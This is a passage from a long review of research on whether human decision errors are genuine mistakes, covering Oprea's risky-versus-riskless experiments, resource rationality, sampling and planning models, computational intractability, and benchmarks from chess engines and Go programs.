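Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depends on using the median. Even among people who got every question right, average valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and about 75% of the individual errors were in that direction. Both sides can be right, because if just over half of a group gives the correct value and the rest err mostly one way, the median will be correct even though the average is off.

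Oprea also objected to treating the questions as a test of understanding. He had designed them to teach, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. People who made more errors on the questions also showed a stronger pattern with lotteries, which is hard to explain if their only problem was mistaking mirrors for lotteries. In his view, the errors mainly reflect low effort, which is one way complexity leads to mistakes. His argument rests on the correlation between people's errors with lotteries and their errors with mirrors, which remained about as strong among people who got every question right. He added that he had never claimed lotteries and mirrors were the same.

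The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On the four problems about gains, someone answering at random between $0 and $25 would err in the direction prospect theory predicts about 83% of the time, because most of the scale lies on that side of the right answer. Carelessness could explain the correlation too, since people who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries. But a careless answer about a lottery doesn't reveal a taste for risk either, so this explanation supports part of Oprea's conclusion while undermining its extension to other experiments. If earlier participants were much less confused, as the figures for incoherent answers suggest, then mistakes probably explain less of their behaviour. In a later experiment by Wu, people made simple choices between two options, where random answers pull the results towards an even split instead of towards prospect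 theory. They took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes what follows from it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the pattern "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and they derived it from general features of perception that also apply where there is no risk. On this view, finding the pattern in mirrors supports prospect theory. Wakker attributes much of the confusion to the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people's choices reveal, including mistakes, whereas Oprea uses it only for what people would choose if they valued everything correctly. Clarifying the word resolves much of the disagreement. Prospect theory describes what people do, but how much of that comes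 from their aims and how much from their planner remains an open question.

### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared Oprea's method with two others. They ask whether a choice is improvable, meaning that an adviser who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and calculated perfectly would have chosen differently. This covers more than mistakes, because a shortcut that saves a lot of effort may be sensible even if the adviser could do better.

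Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments covering more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical problem, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 more than the lottery's average payout in half the problems and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take it half the time. People took it about three times in four. Economists find this much caution hard to explain when so little money is at stake, and the team wanted to know whether it was a mistake.

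The most established test checks whether people understand their options. Bernheim and colleagues had participants fill in tables showing how likely each payment was, and 11% of the tables contained errors. Participants who filled them in correctly took the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who didn't, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. But the test assumes that the researcher has asked about everything that matters, which may be wrong. When participants only had to say which of two fixed payments was larger, about a quarter of the wrong answers came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

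Another test treats low confidence as a sign of error. When people rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the certain amount only 43% of the time, compared with 78% when they were more confident. By this test, the people who gamble are making a mistake. Oprea's method implies instead that caution is the mistake. In the riskless problems, one payment was given as a plain figure and the other as a calculation, such as 0.8 × $30. People chose the plain figure 64% of the time, when correct choices would have made it 50%. This resembles their caution about lotteries, even though these problems involved no risk.

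Bernheim and colleagues then asked another 600 people why they had felt less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, were top-rated for only 22%. Someone can be unsure of winning a gamble but sure that taking it was right. Many people evidently mix these two judgments when they rate their confidence, although the test assumes they keep them separate.

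People's choices in risky and riskless problems looked alike largely because of confusion about the riskless ones. When people's tables showed that they thought a riskless problem involved risk, they chose the plain figure 71% of the time. When they understood that there was no risk, they chose it 53% of the time, close to the correct 50%. A further experiment with 1,200 people used descriptions like Oprea's, with bags of tickets in place of boxes. Those who made no errors on the comprehension questions chose the "safe" option in 49% of riskless problems and 81% of risky ones. Those who made errors were slightly less cautious about real risk, choosing the safe option in 75% of risky problems. This counts against Oprea's suggestion that such errors pick out people who make little effort and take the same shortcuts everywhere, although in his own data people who made errors were more cautious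 about real risk.

This is good evidence that the caution isn't just a mistake in arithmetic. It doesn't show that the caution is a genuine preference, because all three tests can miss errors. The evidence also concerns caution over small sums and the common ratio effect, whereas Oprea mainly studied how people value unlikely and likely payments and losses. People still found the riskless problems hard. Even when a notice reminded them that there was no risk, they chose the smaller payment 27% of the time, though their errors no longer clearly favoured the "safe" option.

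Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could show that a person's aims are mistaken. Their example is someone who has a lot of sugary drinks. Researchers can show that this person doesn't know the health risks or forgot to consider them. But if the person knows all the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, researchers have no other facts that would show a mistake. The same is true of a lottery player who can state the odds correctly and buys a ticket anyway.

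### Inferring aims and biases together

Computer scientists have tried to write programs that infer people's aims from their behaviour, partly so that machines can help people. The usual method assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random, so it goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the lottery player buys 52 tickets in a year, such a program would infer that he likes buying tickets, even if he hates losing money and has misjudged the odds.

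An alternative is to give the program a list of possible biases as well as possible aims, and have it search for the combination that best fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards so much weight that people abandon their own plans. Suppose that on Monday the lottery player turns down a subscription for Friday's draw, but on Friday he buys a ticket at the counter. A man who simply likes the lottery would probably have taken the subscription, so the program would favour hyperbolic discounting. But perhaps he enjoys buying on impulse, which a subscription would prevent. The program can reject that explanation only if it is on the list and fits worse, and here it fits perfectly well.

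Other programs learn the planner from examples. Some start from the assumption that people are nearly rational and adjust from there. Others learn from tasks in which the person's aims are known, on the assumption that the person plans the same way elsewhere. Oprea made a similar assumption about mirrors and lotteries, as did Enke and Shubatt when they used errors on problems with a right answer to predict noise in ordinary choices. The assumption is reasonable if the tasks are alike, but the experiments with riskless problems show how easily two tasks can look alike to a researcher while people treat them differently.

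*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) focuses on memory. Someone searching unlikely places for a lost phone looks irrational until we learn that they have misremembered where they last used it. In the paper's model, a person's memories decay at an unknown rate, and the person acts almost perfectly on the resulting beliefs. To estimate the rate, a program simulates many ways the memories could have gone wrong under each of many possible rates. After every action, it gives more weight to the rates that made the action likely. In a simulated maze, where an agent had to remember an object and go to the matching exit, the program found the true rate in fewer than 100 steps.

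The method could do this because it was given the maze, the agent's goal and the general way in which the agent forgot, so it had to infer only the agent's beliefs and a single number for the limit on its planning. The simulated agents forgot in exactly the way the model assumed. Zhu, Katt and Kaski have not yet tried the method on people, who may forget in other ways and have other goals.

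## Comparing people with the best a limited mind could do

Someone whose memory has faded can search for a phone as sensibly as possible and still look in the wrong rooms. To call the search irrational, an observer would have to show that a person with the same memory could have searched better. The same applies to limits on time and effort. If avoiding some wrong answers would take more time or effort than it is worth, accepting them is reasonable, and only the other errors count as avoidable.

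This splits the gap between a person and a perfect reasoner into two parts:

total shortfall = (perfect reasoner − best limited reasoner) + (best limited reasoner − person)

Even the best reasoner with limited resources would fall short of a perfect one, so people's errors are avoidable only to the extent that they do worse than that limited reasoner. Researchers can observe what people do and can often calculate the perfect answer, but working out what the best limited reasoner would do is much harder.

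### Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option leaves open how good is good enough. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave computer scientists an exact standard. Take a machine M with a certain speed and memory, and an environment E in which it has to act. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run would score higher on average in E:

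best program = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the average score. It reflects thinking time automatically, because the environment keeps changing while the program calculates. A chess program that needs a century to find the perfect move will lose on time, so it scores worse than one that finds a decent move in ten seconds.

Bounded optimality is a standard for a whole program rather than for each move. A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes make a blunder that another minute of computation would have prevented, because a program that spent the extra minute on every such position would run out of time elsewhere. One bad answer therefore can't show that a person falls short of this standard.

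Lieder (2020) applies the idea to people, and defines rationality as using strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call this resource rationality. The best strategy is the one with the highest value after subtracting the cost of thinking:

value of a strategy = expected value of the result − expected cost of thinking

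Suppose a woman is comparing phone contracts. An hour of comparing saves her $30 on average, and a second hour saves another $4. If an hour of her time is worth $15, she should stop after the first, even though she will often miss the cheapest contract.

A researcher doing this kind of analysis first states the problem the person faces and what counts as a good result. The researcher then lists the mental operations the person could use, estimates the time and effort each takes, and calculates which way of combining them gives the best result after accounting for that time and effort. Finally, the researcher compares this strategy with what people do. If they differ, the researcher can revise the list of operations or the estimates and test the new version on new data.

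### How many possibilities to imagine

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, used this approach to ask how long people should think before choosing. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. She takes a sample by imagining one way the traffic might be today and noting which route would be faster. The bridge is the better choice, and each sample has a 0.7 probability of favouring it.

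If she imagines three cases and goes with the majority, she picks the bridge when all three favour it or when exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation for five samples gives 0.837. Extra samples make her more accurate, but each adds less than the one before, and each takes time. The table shows how many good choices she could make in an hour if each sample takes one second and each choice takes a further 1 or 60 seconds to carry out.

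| Samples per choice | Picks the better option | Good choices per hour (1 second to act) | Good choices per hour (60 seconds to act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 1,800 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 1,260 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 78% | 706 | 44.8 |
| 5 | 84% | 502 | 46.4 |

When acting takes a second, one sample yields more right choices an hour than three or five. Guessing without a sample yields even more, but only because wrong choices carry no penalty here. If each wrong choice cancels out a right one, guessing averages a net zero, and one sample does best, with a net 720 right choices an hour, compared with 511 for three and 404 for five.

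When acting takes a minute, a few more seconds of thought hardly slow her down, so five samples are better than one. Nine would be best, giving her 47.0 good choices an hour. If thinking took no time, she could make 60. So if she always stops after one sample, she makes about 19 fewer good choices an hour than a perfect reasoner would. She loses about 13 of these because thinking takes time, and she could avoid losing the other six or so by taking nine samples.

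Even the better option can turn out badly. If the bridge is faster on 70% of such days, a driver who always takes it will still be wrong on 30% of them. Vul and colleagues judge choices by how they turn out, averaging over easy and hard ones. On their assumptions, guessing is right 50% of the time, choosing from one sample 67%, from five samples 71%, and with unlimited thought only 75%. One sample gives two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that unlimited thought would give. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, they find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. They guess that the ratio in most laboratory experiments is around ten.

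This might explain a habit called probability matching. Suppose a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30%, and people have to predict each flash. Many predict "left" about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always predicting "left" would make them right on 70%. People who drew one sample before each prediction would also say "left" about 70% of the time. Vul and colleagues also found that, across 25 earlier experiments, people behaved as if they drew more samples when more money was at stake (a correlation of 0.61), though the experiments differed in other ways too.

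However, the effort of thinking can't fully explain why people fail to use the most accurate strategy for this task, because that strategy is also one of the easiest. Someone who has noticed that "left" is more common can say it every time without imagining anything.

A few samples can also miss a rare disaster. In Russian roulette, one chamber in six holds a bullet. A player who imagines one outcome will overlook the bullet five times in six, and one who imagines five outcomes will overlook it 40% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they really happen. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* offers a similar explanation of the availability bias, in which people overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind. Someone who remembers a car crash better than their many safe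 drives home will overestimate the risk of a crash, but is less likely to forget that risk when deciding how fast to drive.

### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

The driver's samples are independent of each other, but people often seem to start from one idea and change it a little at a time, so their early guesses stay close to the starting point. Vul and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis that would explain anchoring. In it, Lieder, Griffiths and Noah Goodman argued that when each step takes time or effort, it can be best to stop after very few, even though this leaves a bias toward the starting point.

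Light takes about 43 minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Suppose a student estimates this time by adjusting a starting number, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The student could work out the answer with enough thought, but stops once the error is below 15 minutes, because the next step would remove less than three minutes of error and isn't worth the effort. Starting from 80, the student takes five steps and answers 55. Starting from 20, the student takes two steps and answers 28. Both answers are too close to the starting number, although the student stopped at a sensible point each time.

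With these invented figures, each extra point in the starting number adds a little under half a minute to the answer, about as much as it did for the students in Nairobi. The account also predicts that people will adjust further when accuracy is worth more, but the large bonus in Nairobi did not reduce anchoring. Perhaps the students knew so little about the distance to Jupiter that adjusting further would not have brought them any closer.

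### Planning a route

Researchers can't see how people plan in their heads, so psychologists designed a game that makes planning visible. They used it and a variant in four online experiments with 777 participants in total. Players guide a cartoon spider across a web, gaining or losing points at each spot they land on. In the first experiment, each spot was worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Players could click on a spot to reveal its value, but each click made them wait three seconds. They could stop clicking at any time and choose a route of three moves.

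A click is valuable only if it could change the player's choice. Suppose route A is worth 5 points, and route B is worth 0 plus the value of one spot that the player has not yet revealed. Route B is better only if that spot is worth +10. There is a one in four chance of this, and switching to route B would then gain the player 5 points, so the click is worth 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 points on average. If route A were worth 10 points, nothing at that spot could make route B better, and the click would be worthless. A good planner therefore stops when one route is far enough ahead of the next best.

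The experimenters calculated the best clicking strategy for any given cost per click and compared it with what people did. People scored 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points less than the best strategy could have with the same number of clicks. They fell short partly because they gave too little weight to how far the leading route was ahead of the second-best one.

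People also changed their strategy to suit the web. When the largest gains and losses were at the start of each path, they compared the first spots before looking further along any path. When the largest were at the end, they followed a path to its end, accepting small losses on the way. In a version that let them click anywhere, they went straight to the end spots. But when large values could be anywhere, they tended to work forwards from the spider even where another order would have been just as good. For 92% of their clicks, the spot before the one they clicked was already visible, compared with 76% under the best strategy.

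This is good evidence that people can plan well in small problems after some practice. But the game made planning easier than it usually is, because revealed numbers stayed on the screen and players didn't have to remember them.

### Whether a cost can excuse any error

The experimenters didn't know how much each player disliked waiting, so they estimated it from the player's clicks. This leaves the approach open to the objection that even a player who never clicks and moves at random is behaving perfectly if clicking is unpleasant enough. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem, in which an observer who can choose any reward can explain any behaviour. Felso's doctoral dissertation at the University of Tübingen goes further, with a model in which people have several separate planning costs, including one for looking into the future. Planning that seems poor can then be the best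 available to someone with those costs. People may well differ in this way, but each cost added to the model makes it easier to excuse a mistake.

One reply is that a cost estimated from some of a person's choices can be tested against the rest. The experimenters tested their model on data they had not used to fit it. The model predicted which spots people would click, in what order, and when they would stop, and its main adjustable number was the cost of a click. It did better than combinations of simple planning rules in seven of the eight environments, although the rules had up to nine adjustable numbers.

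Researchers can also vary the stakes and see whether people make fewer errors. A larger bonus shouldn't change how much effort thinking takes, so if people make an error to save effort, a large enough bonus should reduce it. The large bonus did not reduce the Nairobi students' errors on the base-rate problems stated in percentages, so by this test, saving effort doesn't explain those errors.

A defender could say that these students had never learned the right calculation, so it wasn't among the operations available to them. That may be true, but a researcher who can freely choose the list of operations can excuse as much as one who can freely choose how much effort each operation takes, so the list needs support from other evidence. For example, the experimenters suggested that people work forwards because it is harder to imagine a plan in reverse. They had seen the same habit in a fourth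 experiment, where people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices. They looked up a city out of order only 7% of the time, and did so more often when it was more useful.

Another problem is that finding the best strategy also takes thought. One theory of planning holds that people choose the simplified picture of their surroundings that best balances usefulness and effort. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that to know exactly how useful a simplified picture is, a person would also have to plan with the full one. That would take more work than using the full picture from the start.

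In Chen and colleagues' own model, a person imagines moving towards the goal, looks just ahead, and notes an obstacle only when it is about to get in the way. They tested this on earlier experiments in which people planned a path through a maze. In two of them, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. The model's predictions of which obstacles people would look at correlated with the results at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the theory that people choose the best simplification. The model was only slightly better than that theory at predicting which obstacles people remembered. In computer simulations, the step-by-step method also gave the best overall balance of path length, effort and memory under most assumptions about how much each matters. So people may come close to the best use of their resources without calculating what it is.

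### Problems that are too hard for any reasoner

The perfect reasoner in these comparisons usually follows Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing some evidence:

P(H given evidence) = P(H) × P(evidence given H) ÷ (the same product added up over every hypothesis)

The difficulty comes from summing over every hypothesis. If a patient could have any combination of ten diseases, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. With 50 diseases there are over a million billion, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 13 days. With 100 diseases it would need about 40 trillion years. Vul and colleagues give the example of working out which of six things cause which others, a problem with over three million possible answers.

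A problem with a large number of possible answers can still be easy if there is a shortcut. Ten books can stand on a shelf in over three million orders, but a person can alphabetise them in a minute. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can always solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They know of no such method for Bayesian inference in general, and have good reason to think none exists.

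Iris van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham argued in 2011 that settling for an approximate answer doesn't solve the problem, because finding an adequate approximation can also be intractable. This matters for the driver, who did well with one or two samples because each came from the correct probabilities. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing even one such sample may take a lot of calculation, so needing only a few samples can hide how hard the problem is.

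Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision maker who sees a signal, such as a company's accounts or the result of a drug trial. They know the process that produced the signal, but have to work out how likely each signal is in each situation. Liu proves that no tractable method can always find the best action, unless one action is best whatever the situation. The proof uses a signal whose meaning depends on whether a logical formula is true for more than half of its possible inputs. Anyone who could always interpret such signals quickly could also answer that question quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible in general.

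Accepting a slightly worse action doesn't help if the method has to work for every signal. Suppose a doctor's choices have these values:

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Don't treat | 2 | 10 |

A doctor who ignores the tests and treats everyone always gets at least 60% of the best possible value. Liu's second theorem shows that, under another standard assumption about which problems are hard, no tractable method can guarantee even 61% for every result of every possible test.

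The doctor has a better chance if the test has few possible results and the doctor only needs to do well for most of them. The doctor can then imagine many patients, some ill and some healthy, work out what result each would get, and remember which action was best for each result. This fails when the result is a long report with an enormous number of possible versions, because hardly any imagined patients would have the same report as the real one.

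These worst-case theorems show that every quick method fails on some problems, but those problems may be nothing like the ones people face. Still, the theorems show that exact Bayesian reasoning is the wrong benchmark for any real mind in complicated situations, since no reasoner, however fast, could achieve it in all of them. They don't rule it out for laboratory puzzles such as the breast cancer problem, which has two hypotheses and takes a few lines of arithmetic.

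### When a new method is worth more than more effort

A person struggling to finish a calculation can keep going, give up, or look for a shorter method. In *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, Aenugu (2026) argues that mathematicians' limits pushed them to look for better methods, and that this has often led to progress. John Napier wrote in 1614 that nothing in mathematics was more tedious than long multiplications and divisions. His logarithms replaced multiplication with addition.

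Aenugu proposes that a new method is worth looking for when:

expected cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < expected cost of carrying on as before

Suppose an astronomer has 3,000 multiplications to do and each takes ten minutes, for a total of 500 hours. With logarithms, each would take two minutes, for a total of 100 hours, so inventing logarithms would save the astronomer time if it took less than 400 hours. Napier took far longer to invent them, but other people could use them for centuries, and Aenugu's account also includes savings on later problems.

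Grouping ideas saves effort in a similar way. Someone who can compare only four things at a time could look through 1,024 items one by one. If the items are sorted into groups of four, those groups into larger groups of four, and so on, the person makes five choices among four options and looks at only 20 things.

Aenugu bases the argument on well-known successes from the history of mathematics and reports no experiments. Tedium and frustration also lead people to abandon problems, and those cases leave fewer records. The history doesn't show that a mathematician with a much better memory would have invented less, but it does show that a person can sometimes overcome a fixed limit with a better method.

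### Which errors more computation should remove

Extra computation helps people who already have a sound method but stop too soon. It should improve the driver's choice of route and the spider's path, and it would let people finish multiplying 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 instead of guessing. If Zhu and colleagues are right that people hedge because they consider only a few cases, extra computation should also bring probability estimates closer to the truth. It should also reduce anchoring if anchoring comes from stopping early, though the results from Nairobi give reason to doubt this.

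Researchers can vary the amount of computation more easily in language models than in people. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational*, gave models a list of variables and the results of several trials, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. When a model had to answer at once, its accuracy soon collapsed as the list grew. The same model did much better when it could write out its reasoning first, but it still had trouble with rules such as "one or the other but not both". A related model, trained to reason at length, stayed almost perfectly accurate.

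More computation helps a person much less if their picture of the world is wrong. Suppose a roulette player believes that a number becomes more likely the longer it goes without coming up. Imagining a million spins instead of ten would make the player more confident that 17 is overdue, because the imagined spins would all follow the same mistaken rule.

The card task and the Linda problem take so little computation that a shortage of it can't be the main reason people fail them. A faster mind with the same habits would make the same mistakes. If people judge arguments by a faulty standard, more thinking wouldn't correct it, because they would judge each new argument by the same standard.

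## Comparing people with known right answers and stronger players

To work out what the best limited reasoner would do, researchers have to guess which mental operations people can use and how much time and effort each one takes. They can avoid these guesses by comparing people's answers with a benchmark, an outside source of correct or better answers. The best benchmarks come from board games. Computers have solved some chess positions, and in the rest, programs that play far better than any human can score each move. Because these programs are recent, researchers can also check whether experts improved once better answers became available, which is a clue to how deep their errors went.

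### Chess positions with a known answer

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces on the board. Programmers have solved all of these by working backwards from positions in which the game is over, finding every position from which a player can force one of those endings, and so on. The resulting tablebase lists the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly.

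This allows an exact definition of an error: a move that worsens the result the player could have guaranteed, such as one that turns a certain win into a draw. Winning more slowly than necessary is not an error. Anderson and colleagues excluded positions that were already lost, since no move could make them worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on a free internet chess server and 880,000 by the world's strongest tournament players.

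Some positions offer many more ways to go wrong than others. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them are errors, someone moving at random would err half the time. Anderson and colleagues call this proportion the blunder potential, β. They then suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular bad one, which gives:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

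The value of c that best fits the data is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When half the moves are errors, the formula gives these rates:

amateurs: 0.5 ÷ (15 − 14 × 0.5) = 0.5 ÷ 8 = 6.3%

top players: 0.5 ÷ (100 − 99 × 0.5) = 0.5 ÷ 50.5 = 1.0%

The same calculation for safer and more dangerous positions gives:

| Share of moves that are errors | Amateurs | Top players |
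|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

These figures come from the fitted formula, not from counts of actual mistakes, though the formula follows the real error rates fairly closely. The two groups also differed in time limits as well as skill, and many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game.

According to the formula, a top player in a very dangerous position errs more often than an amateur in a moderately dangerous one, and the same was true in real games. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made errors more often when 90% of moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. Among the amateurs, raising the share of bad moves by 20 percentage points increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. That is a huge difference in skill, since a player with a 600-point advantage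 should win about 97% of the points in a match.

Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual errors. They used a set of amateur moves, half of them errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from the position alone were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings alone and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the position didn't improve the predictions. Skill still matters, though. When they looked separately at each of 25 positions with many errors, predictions from ratings alone were right 62% of the time.

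Difficulty also matters in the classic reasoning puzzles. The Linda problem is something like a game position with many bad moves, so its 85% failure rate partly measures how difficult the problem is.

In some common positions, stronger amateurs made more errors than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a certain win and could do no worse than draw, so giving the win away wasn't a risk worth taking. Anderson and colleagues don't explain the pattern. Perhaps stronger players have learned a rule that usually works but fails in these positions. If so, some errors come with expertise, and more practice of the same kind wouldn't remove them.

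### An engine of equal strength

A tablebase plays perfectly, so falling short of it doesn't show that a player could have avoided the mistake. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compares professionals with a chess program, or engine, about as strong as they were. It uses 106,391 moves from around 2,000 tournament games between players rated at least 2500.

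A much stronger engine measured how much advantage each move lost, in pawns, the usual unit in chess. In one game, Black's best move would have left White ahead by 0.95 of a pawn, but Black chose a move that left White ahead by 1.14, a loss of 0.19. Strittmatter and colleagues then limited how far ahead the engine could search, until it played at a rating of about 2700. They had this weakened engine choose a move in every position the humans had faced. If its move in Black's position had lost 0.10 of a pawn, the human would have done 0.09 worse than an equally strong engine.

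On 60% of moves, the human and the weakened engine did equally well. The table shows, in percentage points, how circumstances changed the chance that the human did better or worse.

| Circumstance | Human does better | Human does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn, compared with level | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Behind by more than half a pawn, compared with level | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
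| Twenty moves later in the game | −3.6 | −0.2 |

Professionals seem to relax or play safe when ahead and to play better when behind. They also do worse when short of time, and late in the game they find fewer moves that beat the engine's. The engine doesn't get nervous or tired, so these changes come from something other than the difficulty of the position. The improvement when behind is uncertain, though, because when Strittmatter and colleagues measured the size of the differences between the players' moves and the engine's instead of counting them, players who were behind did slightly worse overall. Their occasional bad moves must therefore have been large errors.

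Some of these differences may not be mistakes. A player who is winning easily may give up a little of the advantage to reach a simpler position, which is sensible if it makes the win more certain. The judging engine scores the position, so it still counts the lost advantage against the player. Even in chess, where everyone knows what counts as winning, it can therefore be hard to tell whether a player made a mistake or was aiming for something the engine doesn't score.

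In the analysis by Strittmatter and colleagues, the chance that a move differed from the engine's rose by about 2 percentage points with each extra minute spent on it, and most of the increase was in moves worse than the engine's. In their summary, however, they say that faster moves differ more often. Anderson and colleagues also found more errors on moves that took longer. These results don't show that thinking is harmful, since people think longest when they don't know what to do.

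An engine weakened to a human's strength also doesn't have the same limits as the human. An engine of this type looks at 10 million or more positions a second on an ordinary computer, while a human looks at very few and makes up the difference by judging which moves deserve attention. So the weakened engine is a fair opponent, but it doesn't show how well a human brain could play at its best, which a test of resource rationality would need.

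A chess engine's score can be a poor measure of how hard a position is for people, even when the engine is much stronger than any human. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish 18 scored as level to within a tenth of a pawn. These positions came up 16.1 million times in a month of online games. Some favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points. If the engine's score captured everything that matters, players with equal ratings would have done about equally well with either colour, apart from White's usual small edge.

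Park checked that this wasn't chance by dividing the players into two groups with no accounts in common. If a position in one group was one point better for White than other positions from the same opening, it was on average 0.69 points better in the other group. The pattern also held in games played eight months later. The player on the worse side took longer to move, which suggests that these positions are harder for one side to play. But people choose their openings and may know the ones they choose unusually well. Park plans to test the cause with an experiment that will assign positions at random. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

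### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Other programs better than any human followed within two years, and professionals could study with a stronger player for the first time.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo, a strong Go program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 100 − (52 − 49) = 97.

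This only works if the judge is better than the players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the same question, points out that a program no better than humans couldn't recognise an improvement in their play.

The quality of professional moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016 these new moves came earlier in the game and improved by about 1.1 percentage points of winning chance, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary moves. Before 2016, a new move lowered a player's winning chance by about 0.6 points more than an ordinary move did. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points.

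The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, of which each player makes 30. If gains of 0.6 percentage points per move simply add up, a player who improved this much would be about 18 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent who hadn't.

Memorising the program's exact moves can't fully explain why the professionals improved. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves after the 20th also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. They may still have picked up general habits from the programs without understanding the reasons for them.

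The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw these programs, so something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, much as its predecessors did. If such programs share some mistaken preferences, a human who adopted them would get a higher rating from KataGo without playing better. Still, such a sudden improvement after 66 years of little change would be quite a coincidence if the programs had nothing to do with it.

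Professionals had studied Go full time for generations, and their play had hardly improved by this measure. If the programs caused the later improvement, at least part of the earlier shortfall came from inherited ideas about good play that players could replace within a few years, since their brains were the same in 2018 as in 2015. A fixed limit of the brain may well explain some of the remaining gap between professionals and the programs.

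### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The Go players learned in their own way, and nobody controlled what they saw. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a small teaching experiment with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so Schut and colleagues searched the numbers its network computes when it evaluates a position. They looked for patterns that separated positions where the program used a particular idea from positions where it didn't. They kept only the patterns that seemed new compared with human play and that another program could learn from examples. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining idea and used them as puzzles.

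Four top grandmasters solved some of these puzzles unaided, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after the teaching than before.

But each grandmaster was given only 12 to 16 puzzles per phase, and the smallest of the four gains was one extra puzzle. If a player would normally match AlphaZero on half of 12 puzzles, luck alone would typically change the score by two or three puzzles from one phase to the next, so a single player's one-puzzle gain means little. The fact that all four improved is more impressive, because luck would produce that only about 3% of the time. Still, there was no untaught group, so practice with this type of puzzle could have helped too. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, and the experiment didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more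 games.

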